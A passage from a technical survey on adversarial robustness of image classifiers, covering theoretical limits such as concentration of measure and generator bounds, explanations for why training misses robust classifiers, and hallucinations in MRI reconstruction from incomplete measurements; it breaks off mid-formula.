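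Other kinds of data can be much less separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 other datasets and found that five contained examples with nearly identical features but different labels. In the worst case, separating the classes meant discarding 32 percent of the examples. Poor separation occurred mostly in datasets with only yes-or-no features. If recording the data so coarsely removed the information that distinguished the classes, no classifier can recover it.

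Good separation between classes in an image dataset is only limited evidence of a large task margin, because the margin depends on every possible input and the dataset contains only a few. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that measuring separation this way covers only the surroundings of the sampled points. The nearest sampled image from another class can therefore be much farther away than the nearest possible one. For example, suppose numbers from 0 to 1 are "small" and numbers from 1 to 2 are "large", and we draw 100 of each at random. The classes touch at 1, but the gap between them in the sample averages about 0.02. Adding examples can only narrow the gap, and in high dimensions it narrows very slowly because random points are far apart.

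### When the limit itself is ill-conditioned

The lowest possible risk can also jump when the data change very slightly. If the close cat and dog were exactly 2 apart, the attacker could still bring them together, and the lowest possible risk would be 1/8. Moving either one a billionth farther away would lower that risk to zero.

*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely points, each from a different class, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical changes, and the attacker may move each point by up to 1. The attacker can move all three to (0, 0), so the lowest possible risk is 2/3. If the third point starts at (−1 − 1/n, 0) instead, the attacker can no longer make it coincide with either of the others, however large n is, and the lowest possible risk drops to 1/3. As a function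 of the data distribution, the lowest possible risk therefore has an infinite condition number at the original arrangement.

Kim and Kwon show that a tiny change to the distribution can make the limit much lower, but not much higher. A large random sample is a slightly changed version of the distribution it comes from, so the limit calculated from it can be far too low. Sampling can therefore make sensitivity that comes from the task look like a fault of the model.

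The jumps come from the hard cutoff at ε. Kim and Kwon replace it with a penalty that rises smoothly with distance, such as the square of the distance divided by ε. They prove that, as the sample grows, the best classifier for the sample then approaches a best classifier for the whole distribution. Their general guarantee on how fast this happens is weak. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, the bound on the excess risk shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples. Halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many examples in 10 dimensions and about 10³⁰ times as many in 100. The rate can be faster when the data fill only part of the space.

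### Pictures from a smooth generator

A sample doesn't include every possible input, so some researchers have made assumptions about the entire distribution. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that pictures come from a generator, a function g that turns a list z of d random numbers into a picture g(z). The numbers are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The generator is assumed to be smooth, meaning that moving z by a distance r moves the picture by at most L · r, for some constant L. The paper also assumes that no label covers more than half of the pictures.

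Any classifier divides the possible lists z into regions, one for each label. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a standard normal number is below a. By a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a region has probability Φ(a), then the region together with all points within r of it has a probability of at least Φ(a + r). A region with a flat boundary grows exactly this slowly, and no other shape grows more slowly. For each label, the lists with any other label have a total probability of at least 1/2, so most lists are within a few units of a different label. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the share of pictures whose label changes within a distance η is at least

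1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L, the bound is 83 percent. For two equally common classes, a sharper version gives at least 95 percent, and a flat boundary between the two regions can achieve that minimum.

Whether 2L is a small change depends on d. A list of d standard normal numbers has a length of about √d. If the pictures are scaled to the same typical length and L is 1, a change of 2L is 20 percent of a picture's typical length for d = 100 and 2 percent for d = 10,000. In high dimensions, most lists are long but lie only a few units from a boundary.

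The theorem holds for every way of labelling the pictures, including the correct one. If all its assumptions held with a large d and a small L, tiny changes would alter the correct label of most pictures, and people would see the difference. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also conclude that if human vision withstands small changes, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

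Fawzi and colleagues calculated the limit for generators with d = 100, trained on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-10. For any classifier, a change of at most 36 percent of a typical picture's length is enough to change the label of at least a quarter of the house-number pictures. For CIFAR-10, the figure is 10 percent. The trained classifiers were far more fragile. Even for the most robust network in each test, a quarter of the pictures changed label within 1.4 percent for the house numbers and 0.2 percent for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit is 50 times as large as what the network achieved. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that their limits are too high because they used a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness, so perhaps no classifier could close the whole gap.

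The assumption of a single smooth generator is the most doubtful one. Such a generator can gradually turn a cat into a dog, and the right label has to change at some point between them. Real cats and dogs may have no such pictures between them. In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) allow a separate generator for each class. The classes can then lie far apart, and the limit may not apply at all to a perfect classifier. To obtain a bound, they assume that the classifier already makes some errors. If it mislabels 5 percent of each class and an attacker can change each picture by L, the inequality gives an adversarial risk of at least Φ(−1.64 + 1), or about 26 percent. On artificial pictures modelled on MNIST and on the photograph collection ImageNet, they too found a large gap between the limit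 and the best trained classifiers.

### Concentration of measure

If a classifier makes errors, its robustness has a limit that can be derived without a generator. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier labels wrongly, where each input is judged by its own correct label. An attacker can turn an input into an error exactly when it lies within ε of E, so the adversarial risk is the probability of the set formed by enlarging E by ε on all sides. This risk is at least the smallest probability that any set as probable as E can have after the same enlargement.

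A distribution is concentrated if every set with a noticeable probability lies close to almost all inputs. For example, in a standard normal distribution with any number of dimensions, enlarging a set of probability 1 percent by a distance of 4.65 raises its probability to at least 99 percent. That distance is small in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, where a typical point is about 55 from the origin. A classifier that was wrong on just 1 percent of data from this distribution would have an error within 4.65 of nearly every input. It would be easy to attack even if the right label stayed constant over much larger distances.

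The argument applies only if the classifier makes errors and the distribution is concentrated. It does not apply to a perfect classifier, whose error set E is empty, so this limit depends partly on the model's ordinary accuracy. The transport bound applies to perfect classifiers as well.

Real images do not follow a normal distribution, so Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured their concentration in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. Nobody can search all possible sets, so they considered only sets with simple shapes. For changes limited pixel by pixel, they grouped the densest part of the training images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and let E be everything outside the boxes. They adjusted the boxes so that E contained at least a chosen share of the images but gained as few as possible when enlarged. They then counted how many test images fell into E before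 and after the enlargement. For Euclidean changes, they built E from balls instead. They also proved that the estimate converges to the true concentration as the numbers of shapes and images grow together. They found that Bhagoji and colleagues' transport calculations on datasets lacked this guarantee.

The table compares these sets with robust classifiers that other researchers had trained and that made about as many errors on unaltered images.

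| Images | Largest allowed change | Set E before and after enlargement | Trained classifier's error without and with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 per pixel | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1.5 in Euclidean distance | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

For pixel-by-pixel changes to MNIST, the classifier was close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10 it failed on about 53 percent of the images, while an error set of similar size could have caused failures on only 29 percent, so concentration does not explain the other 24 percentage points. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that either training can still improve a lot or something other than concentration prevents it. They did not build a usable classifier with that error set, and they note that learning one could be much harder than showing that the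 set exists.

Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this test, later questioned how closely an estimate from samples matches the real distribution. But if the search missed a better set, the true limit is below 29 percent, and concentration explains even less of the classifier's failures.

### Where the best classifiers stand

In the standard robustness test on CIFAR-10, an attack may change each of an image's 3,072 numbers by up to 8/255, about three percent of the full range. Researchers usually run AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, and count an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. The 2018 classifier in the table's last row correctly labeled 47 percent of the images under the attack used at the time. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 73.71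 percent, 3 percentage points above the previous best, by choosing model and dataset sizes carefully and using better artificial training images and more computation.

Figures from 2026 are no higher:

- *Auto-ART* (2026), which tests ten models from a public ranking, describes one with 70.69 percent as state of the art.
- The robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) range from 27 to 64 percent, and from 16 to 54 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten.
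- A small network in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reached 50.45 percent with an inexpensive training method.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* label 82 to 94 percent of these images correctly, compared with 99.44 percent for an ordinary classifier.

With 73.71 percent accuracy under attack, the best model fails on about 26 percent of the images. This is below the 29 percent limit that Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated for classifiers with an ordinary error of about 14 percent. For an ordinary error of 5.94 percent, similar to that of the most accurate robust models, they found a set that grew to only 18.13 percent. The best model's failure rate is therefore still about 8 percentage points above what concentration would allow, down from 24 in 2019.

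Some of the remaining failures come from the task rather than the model. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their results and found that robust accuracy levels off below 100 percent, however large the model and dataset become. To find out why, they showed people attacked images that their best model had mislabelled, and the people also failed to classify many of them. Bartoldson and colleagues call such images invalid because they no longer show what their original label names. The attacks on these images have exceeded the task margin.

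These images also show why the distances between sampled classes are misleading. CIFAR-10 images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so the transport bound calculated from the dataset is zero. Yet changes of at most ε made some images unrecognisable to people, and the measured distances do not account for these altered images because they were not in the dataset.

The human test does not exactly separate failures caused by the task from those caused by the model. People may also have had trouble with some of the original images, which are only 32 pixels wide, and the attacks were aimed at one network. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend that future attacks account for whether an altered image is still valid, so that a score of 100 percent would mean matching human performance.

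## Why training can miss a robust classifier that exists

The limits that hold for every classifier explain only part of the failures of trained networks. The rest come from the model, but knowing this isn't enough to decide what to change. A robust classifier may exist but be impossible to find from the available examples, impossible to compute in a reasonable time, or easy to find with a different training method.

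### Four explanations

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations:

- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but identifying it requires too much training data.
- The available data suffice, but identifying it from them requires too much computation.
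- Researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

For a given task, perturbation size and acceptable error rate, only one of the four possibilities can be true. A real network's failures can still be a mixture, because people can recognise some attacked CIFAR-10 images but not others.

People recognise most pictures despite small changes, which is good evidence that a robust classifier exists for those pictures. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove a related result for tasks with two classes. If the boundary between the labels may take any shape, the best classifier against changes of size ε has a boundary within a constant times √ε of the Bayes-optimal one, or within a constant times ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is regular enough. Robustness to small changes therefore moves the boundary only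 a little, but even a small move can cause many errors if much of the data lies near the boundary.

A shortage of data is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppose that one of a million candidate classifiers is perfectly robust, and that we want to reject every candidate that an attacker can fool on at least 10 percent of inputs. The probability that the attacker fails to fool such a candidate on any of n random examples is at most 0.9ⁿ, so 175 examples are enough to reject all of them with 99 percent confidence. For a trillion candidates, 306 examples are enough. Bubeck and colleagues prove a general version, in which the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. They apply it to a task in d dimensions for which Schmidt and colleagues had shown that one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes at least about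 √d examples. The general result shows that a number proportional to d is always enough.

Testing a trillion candidates is slow, however, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the dimension. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task on which a broad class of algorithms can do no better. They hide two well-separated patterns, one for each class, in a few randomly chosen directions of a high-dimensional normal distribution. The patterns match the normal distribution in their means, variances and many higher moments, so an algorithm that works with averages of the data learns almost nothing about which directions contain them. A simple linear classifier can label the data accurately, but small changes to the input make it misclassify. A moderate number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier, but these algorithms need exponentially many steps to find one.

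This theorem covers statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data. They include most known training methods, though not nearest-neighbour classifiers. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about computation, but the task is artificial, and the categories of photographs may not be hidden in this way.

The last explanation, that a better algorithm is still missing, is the working assumption of research on defences. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen since 2018, so improvement was possible. But the best result, by Bartoldson and colleagues, used both better artificial training images and more computation, so it does not show which of the two had been lacking.

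### When more data makes a method less robust

In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) distinguish three kinds of robustness to explain why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Distributional robustness is the robustness a training method reaches as the number of examples grows without limit. Finite-sample robustness is what it reaches with a given number of examples. Algorithmic robustness concerns the differences between training methods. They compare the three to bias, variance and algorithmic effects in the standard theory of prediction errors.

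The "distributional" limit depends on the training method as well as the data. Take a region of inputs where 90 percent of the examples are cats and 10 percent are dogs, mixed at random. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels every input in the region "cat", so it is right 90 percent of the time and small changes within the region do not affect its output. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. As the training set grows, its accuracy approaches 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. The nearest dog to any input also gets closer, so the change needed to flip a "cat" label shrinks toward zero, and the classifier loses all the robustness that the Bayes-optimal classifier has on the same data.

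Taking a vote among the k nearest examples solves this problem if k is large enough. Wang and colleagues prove that the method becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier if k grows at least as fast as √(d·n·log n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images, this is about 41,000, so most of the training set would vote on every image. They consider such values impractical and instead propose removing examples that lie too close to an example of the other class, except those whose labels are clearly right, and then copying the label of the nearest remaining example.

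### Images whose best classifier is computable

An experiment can separate these causes if the experimenter knows the best classifier. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) created 15 datasets with a known best classifier. Twelve contain faces modelled on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and three contain handwritten digits modelled on MNIST. Each dataset has two classes, such as smiling and not smiling.

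The images for each class were drawn from a statistical model fitted to real images of that class. The model is a mixture of many bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, each wide in a few directions (ten for faces, six for digits) and narrow in all the others. The wide directions represent the ways in which similar images differ. The generated images look realistic but slightly blurred. Because the formulas for both classes are known, one can calculate which class is more likely to have produced a given image. Choosing that class is Bayes-optimal, and it gave the right label almost 100 percent of the time.

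The robustness of this optimal classifier depends on the widths of the clouds. If two round clouds have the same small width and their centres are a distance D apart, the optimal boundary runs halfway between them, and almost every picture is about D/2 away from it. Richardson and Weiss prove a similar result for clouds that are wide in a few directions, if the widths match across the two classes. Neither result depends on the number of pixels, so high dimension alone does not make the optimal classifier fragile.

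Unequal widths can. Suppose the input is a single number with mean 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 0.001 in class A and 1 in class B. The two bell curves have the same height at a distance from zero of

t ≈ 0.001 × √(2 ln 1000) ≈ 0.0037,

so the optimal classifier answers A within 0.0037 of zero and B everywhere else. It is right about 99.8 percent of the time, but a change of 0.0037 is enough to turn any A into a B. In a picture with thousands of pixels, a single direction of this kind makes almost every member of class A easy to flip.

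Richardson and Weiss made two versions of their datasets. The symmetric version has the same small noise in every cloud, and the asymmetric version adds a much noisier cloud to each class. For male and female faces, the mean Euclidean change needed to fool the optimal classifier was 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. Mean changes below 1.5 were almost invisible, while changes of about 3 were obvious.

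They then trained a convolutional network and support vector machines on the symmetric datasets, where the optimal classifier is robust. A support vector machine separates the classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The boundary is flat in a linear machine but can curve in one with a radial kernel, which compares the input with stored training examples and gives more weight to closer ones. The table gives the results for smiling faces.

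| Classifier | Mean change needed to fool it | Relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 | 100% |
| Support vector machine, radial kernel | 2.23 | 71% |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 | 27% |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0.58 | 18% |

On all 15 datasets, the network was accurate but easy to fool. Making it wider or deeper did not help, and neither did training it on up to a million images. Richardson and Weiss also tried TRADES, a leading form of adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. Only one setting produced a robust network, but it was much less accurate than the optimal classifier or the radial support vector machine.

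For these datasets, the results rule out three of Bubeck and colleagues' explanations. The optimal classifier is robust, so a robust classifier exists. The radial support vector machine achieved most of that robustness from the same images with ordinary computing power, so there was enough data and computation. The cause must be the network or the way it was trained.

### From synthetic images to photographs

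It is less clear how far this conclusion applies to real photographs. Richardson and Weiss imposed the symmetry by giving every cloud the same noise. Real classes may have different noise, for example if the background is perfectly uniform in one class and grainy in the other.

The optimal labels of altered pictures also depend on the assumption that the noise still follows a bell curve far from its center. In the symmetric datasets, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction. The average change that fooled the network was 0.86, which amounts to 86 standard deviations if it points away from the directions in which the faces vary. No training set will ever contain a picture that far out, so the network had no examples from which to learn the optimal label. The radial support vector machine had none either, so its advantage must come from how it labels the space between examples.

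Richardson and Weiss repeated the comparison on real images, using five CelebA tasks and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 categories. The radial support vector machine was again the most robust. On CIFAR-10, however, its accuracy averaged 7 percent lower than the network's, after only brief tuning. Nobody can calculate the optimal classifier for these photographs, so this test cannot rule out that some of the network's fragility was necessary for its higher accuracy.

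*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) illustrates the risk of relying on artificial data. In one experiment, classifiers were trained on artificial data that differed increasingly from the real data. At a certain degree of difference, the best training runs still had the lowest possible error on the real data, while the worst did no better than guessing. This failure could not be predicted from success on the artificial data. Richardson and Weiss's experiment has a similar limit, because it proves that network training can miss a robust classifier, but only evidence from photographs can show that this happens with photographs.

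### Predictive patterns in real datasets

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer evidence that adversarial vulnerability comes from the data. They argue that networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any quantity computed from the image, and call it useful if it correlates with the right label. A useful feature is non-robust if small adversarial changes to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training that rewards only accuracy favours useful features whether or not they are robust.

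The first experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" was an attempt to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. The researchers took a network that adversarial training had already made robust and recorded its internal response to each training image, just before the final scoring step. For each one, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until the robust network responded to it in nearly the same way, then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. A new network trained on these adjusted images in the ordinary way was fairly accurate on normal test images and had some robustness. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

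The second experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a different label, then recorded this false label as correct. To a person, almost the whole dataset looked mislabelled. They chose the false labels at random in one version and based them on the true labels in the other, so that every dog, for instance, might become a "frog". A network that learned what dogs look like from this second version would mislabel every ordinary dog. The table shows how often networks trained on each dataset correctly labelled unaltered test images.

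| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random false labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with false labels that depend on the true ones | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The tiny alterations therefore contained information that also helps to classify real images. This could explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same fragile features. In a test of five network designs, perturbations made for the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from the altered images.

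Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge other causes. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that fool one network but contain nothing another network can learn from. Gabriel Goh found that some information from robust features leaks into the version with random labels, though only enough to explain a small part of the accuracy. This leakage cannot explain the result in the table's last row, where the robust features point to the wrong label.

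A robust classifier can be as accurate as a fragile one, even when the data contains predictive but fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple dataset with many perfectly accurate classifiers, one of which is also perfectly robust. Ordinary training on this dataset produces an accurate but fragile classifier, and only robust training finds the robust one.

### The dataset and the task people have in mind

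Ilyas and colleagues call vulnerability a property of the dataset, which is easy to confuse with sensitivity of the task. Suppose that all the cat pictures in a collection come from a camera that leaves a faint stripe in every image. A classifier that relies on the stripe will be right about every test picture from the same source. If someone adds the stripe to a picture of a dog, the classifier will label it "cat". This change of label is excess sensitivity if the task is to recognise animals, because the right answer is still "dog". But if the task is only to predict the labels in this collection, the stripe is a legitimate clue, possibly the best one available.

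The reference function is different in each case. The task people have in mind requires that pictures which look the same get the same label, but the labels do not express this requirement. More pictures from the same source will not teach the model this requirement, because the stripe still predicts the label. It helps to collect pictures from other cameras or to build the requirement into training, as adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues similarly call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon" and argue that robust models will require people to encode their own assumptions in the training.

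A dataset also leaves the label unspecified for the many inputs that its source never produces. Every label for such an input predicts the data equally well, so the Bayes-optimal label is undefined there and the model's answer depends on the training method. An attacker's altered picture is often an input of this kind. A wrong answer on it then results from both the dataset, which didn't specify the label, and the training method, which generalized from the labeled examples in a way that people reject.

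Non-robust features can also mislead a network on unaltered pictures, because a feature that predicts the label on average can be wrong for a particular picture. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and presents evidence that non-robust features cause the standard networks' errors.

### Flaws of a single training run

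Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, examined how many perturbations use features of the data. They trained four more copies of the attacked network on the same images, each from different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changes the copies' outputs, it probably uses a pattern in the data that all the networks learned. If it changes only the attacked network's output, they call it a bug, meaning a flaw specific to that network's weights.

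On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the weakest successful attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used features. Crawford and colleagues supported this distinction with a second test, in which they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked pictures. Pictures from a standard attack kept their false label 95 percent of the time, while those made specifically not to fool other networks returned to their original label 86 percent of the time. Both bugs and features therefore appear to cause vulnerability, in proportions that depend on the size of the change to the picture.

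Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment that removes non-robust features. Ordinary training on the cleaned images gave 2.0 percent accuracy under attack at the standard size of 8/255, compared with 61.6 percent for adversarial training on the original images. By their measure, the cleaned images still contained non-robust features.

Their method can show that a perturbation's effect isn't specific to one training run, but it can't show whether the cause is the data or something else the runs share. A perturbation that fools all five networks may use a pattern in the data or a weakness that this design and training method produce every time. To tell which, one has to keep the data and change the design or training method, as Richardson and Weiss did with the support vector machine.

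### Networks that use only part of the difference

A feature that looks non-robust can be part of a robust one. Suppose the pictures of two classes differ by 1 in each of 10,000 pixels. The Euclidean distance between the classes is √10,000, or 100, so a boundary halfway between them tolerates any change smaller than 50. A network that uses only one of those pixels separates the classes just as accurately, but a change of 0.5 in that pixel is enough to change its output. Deleting the pixel from the data because it is fragile would remove part of the difference that makes robust classification possible.

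Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, argue that neural networks often miss a robust classifier that exists. For certain linear networks and randomly generated data in d dimensions, they prove that the optimal classifier tolerates changes of size proportional to √d, while a change whose size does not grow with d can make the network misclassify. They also trained small networks with 12 inputs. In the 18 that best matched the theory's assumptions, the change needed to cause an error was on average 36 percent of what the optimal classifier tolerates, close to the predicted 33 percent. They conclude that the fragility comes from the classifier, not from the features of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also places the cause inside the network, but attributes it to superposition, in which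 the same neurons represent several features.

Gao and colleagues' proofs require the network to produce specified outputs for every example. Only one linear function does this, so better training of a linear network could not help. The robust classifier exists, but it lies outside the family of functions that the training searches.

### Networks of a fixed size

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, prove that a fixed network size can have the same effect. Their theorem concerns networks that replace negative numbers with zero between layers, known as ReLU networks. The inputs consist of at least two numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two labels. Let P be the product of (N + 1) over all the hidden layers, where N is the number of neurons in the layer. For certain tasks, and for every distance ε, there are data distributions with the following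 properties. They hold with probability greater than 1 − p once the number of training and test examples together reaches C · max(p⁻³, (q·P)^(3/2)), where C is a constant and q is any whole number of examples:

- Some network of the given size labels all the examples correctly.
- Every network of that size gives a wrong answer within ε of at least q of the examples. The same perturbation works for all q, and it changes at most two of the input numbers.
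- A network of a different size labels all the examples correctly and also stays correct within a small distance of each one.

The proof places the examples along a line, with labels alternating between 0 and 1. The correct label depends only on the position along the line, but a second input number also reveals it. This number is 0 for examples labelled 0 and a tiny amount δ, smaller than ε, for examples labelled 1. Even a small network can classify every example correctly by dividing this number by δ. An attacker can subtract δ from the second number of each example labelled 1, which puts all the examples on the line itself. The network can then no longer use the second number and has to work out the alternating labels from position.

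A network of fixed size cannot follow an unlimited number of label changes. Along a line, its output has at most P straight pieces, and each piece crosses the threshold between the labels at most once. With one hidden layer of 10 neurons, P is 11, so the network's label can change at most 11 times. If 100 examples alternate in label along the line, the network misclassifies at least 44 of them. A large enough network can follow every change and ignore the second number. Bastounis and colleagues note that the small network succeeds by using a feature that predicts the label but is unstable, much like the features Ilyas and colleagues found in images.

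Bastounis and colleagues conclude that neither more data nor adversarial training can remove the instability as long as the architecture stays fixed. This is true of the tasks they construct, but it may not hold for photographs, which need not resemble points with alternating labels. The theorem also requires a very large number of examples. The conditions in the proof make C about 4 million, so for a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, with q = 1 and p = 1/2, the theorem needs at least about 4 billion examples. Adding a second such layer raises this to about 4 trillion. People often choose networks that are very large relative to their data, and the theorem does not cover those.

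The guarantee for the stable network is also extremely weak. With 4 billion examples, it covers changes along the line of at most about 10⁻⁶⁵, although changes to the other inputs don't affect this network. A more careful proof might improve these constants. As it stands, the theorem shows that a fixed architecture can cause instability, but not that it does so in any network people use.

The same paper proves a limit on algorithms that read the training data to finitely many digits, including randomised ones. For each such algorithm, there are training sets for which a best-fitting network exists, but the algorithm has at most a 50% chance of computing that network's outputs correctly. Similar questions arise for networks that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements.

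### Training that approaches robustness too slowly

Training can also move towards a robust classifier but take too long to get there. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two neurons and two training examples, −1 with one label and 1 with the other. The most robust boundary is at 0, halfway between them. The paper proves that gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, converges to this boundary, but for almost every choice of starting weights, the remaining distance after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

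Training slows down because a network learns less from an example it already classifies well. With the exponential loss used in the proof, once each neuron responds to only one of the examples, each step increases the strength of a neuron's response, u, by η·e⁻ᵘ, where η is a small constant that sets the step size. This means eᵘ grows by about η per step, so u grows only like ln(ηt), where t is the number of steps. The position of the boundary is a quantity that approaches a constant, divided by a sum of weights that grows at this logarithmic rate. If the boundary is 0.1 from the best position after 1,000 steps, halving that distance takes about a million steps in total, and halving it again takes about 10¹².

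Smorodinsky and colleagues prove the rate only for the small network, but they expect larger networks to be no faster, since they can contain the same two-neuron arrangement. Faster methods exist for linear classifiers, but it is unclear whether they would lead non-linear networks to equally robust boundaries. In other settings, training does not even move towards the best boundary. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite proofs that the solutions training favours can be less robust than others the same network could represent.

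Slow convergence is hard to distinguish from an unsuitable algorithm. Richardson and Weiss found that more training iterations did not make their networks more robust. The method may have been converging to the wrong boundary, or converging to the right one too slowly for the improvement to show. At a logarithmic rate, going from 100,000 steps to a million would reduce the remaining distance by only 17 percent.

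## Image reconstruction from incomplete measurements

Nobody has a formula for how sensitive a photograph's correct label is, but one can calculate much of the task's sensitivity for a medical scan, because the scanner's physics determines which differences between two bodies show up in the measurements. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the image, and a program computes the image from them. Hospitals often record only some of the coefficients to shorten the scan. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains that such measurements generally do not determine the image, even without noise.

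Working out an unknown object from indirect measurements is called an inverse problem. Here it has the form

y = Ax + e,

where x lists the brightness of every pixel, the matrix A describes the scanner, e is noise and y is the list of measurements. A decoder is any method that turns y into an image, such as a neural network or a classical algorithm. The null space of A, also called its kernel, consists of all changes to the image that leave Ax exactly the same. It can be very large. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, which *SIAM Review* published in 2025, give the example of an image with 256 × 256 pixels and a scan that records a quarter of the coefficients. There are 65,536 unknowns and 16,384 measurements, so the null space has 49,152 dimensions.

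Most changes in the null space would turn a brain scan into an image that doesn't look like a brain. So only the feasible set of y matters, meaning the realistic images that could have produced the measurements y, given how much noise the scanner may add. If two images in this set differ in an important detail, no decoder can tell from y which one is right.

### Two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels with brightnesses a and b, and the scanner measures only their sum, y = a + b. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give y = 1, but they are √2, or about 1.414, apart. The distances from any decoded image to these two add up to at least 1.414, so the decoder's error is at least 0.707 for one of them. Returning (0.5, 0.5) achieves this minimum.

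Suppose the scanner also measures 0.01 × (a − b). The two images then give (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), which are 0.02 apart, so a decoder can recover both if there is no noise. To do so, it must change its output by 1.414 when the measurements change by 0.02, a magnification of about 71. The correct image changes by the same amount, so this sensitivity comes from the task. If a network magnified some change 700 times, the task would account for only about a tenth of that magnification.

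A less accurate decoder can be less sensitive. If an error of 0.2 is allowed on each image, the two outputs can be as close as 1.014, and the magnification drops to about 51. If an error of 0.707 is allowed, the decoder can return (0.5, 0.5) both times and ignore the second measurement. With noise of up to 0.01 in that measurement, no decoder can have a smaller worst-case error, because either image could have produced the reading (1, 0).

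Incomplete measurements can sometimes determine an image uniquely. Suppose the scanner measures only a + 2b, and we know that exactly one pixel is lit, with brightness 1. A reading of 1 then means (1, 0) and a reading of 2 means (0, 1), and the decoder magnifies the difference between readings only 1.41 times. The matrix still has a null space, but no two permitted images differ by a vector in it. Classical compressed sensing methods rely on the same principle when they look for an image that fits the measurements and is sparse, meaning that a few wave-like or edge-like components describe nearly all of it. The task's sensitivity therefore depends on which images are possible as well as on the scanner.

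### How accuracy leads to false details

Reconstructed images sometimes contain realistic details that are not in the patient, or lack details that are. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. A clinical comparison by Hakim and colleagues found good or fair image quality in 94.5 percent of accelerated brain sequences that a neural network had reconstructed, but new artifacts in 84.8 percent. Some of the artifacts looked like possible disease in the temporal lobes until other images of the same patients ruled it out.

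Gottschling and colleagues prove several theorems about how such errors arise. The first concerns a single detail d that the scanner barely registers, so that the size of Ad is at most δ. Suppose a decoder recovers the image x + d with an error of at most δ and never magnifies a measurement change more than L times. If the true image is x, without the detail, and the noise is at most δ, the measurements differ by at most 2δ from those of x + d. The output can therefore differ by at most 2Lδ, so the decoder returns an image within

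(1 + 2L) · δ

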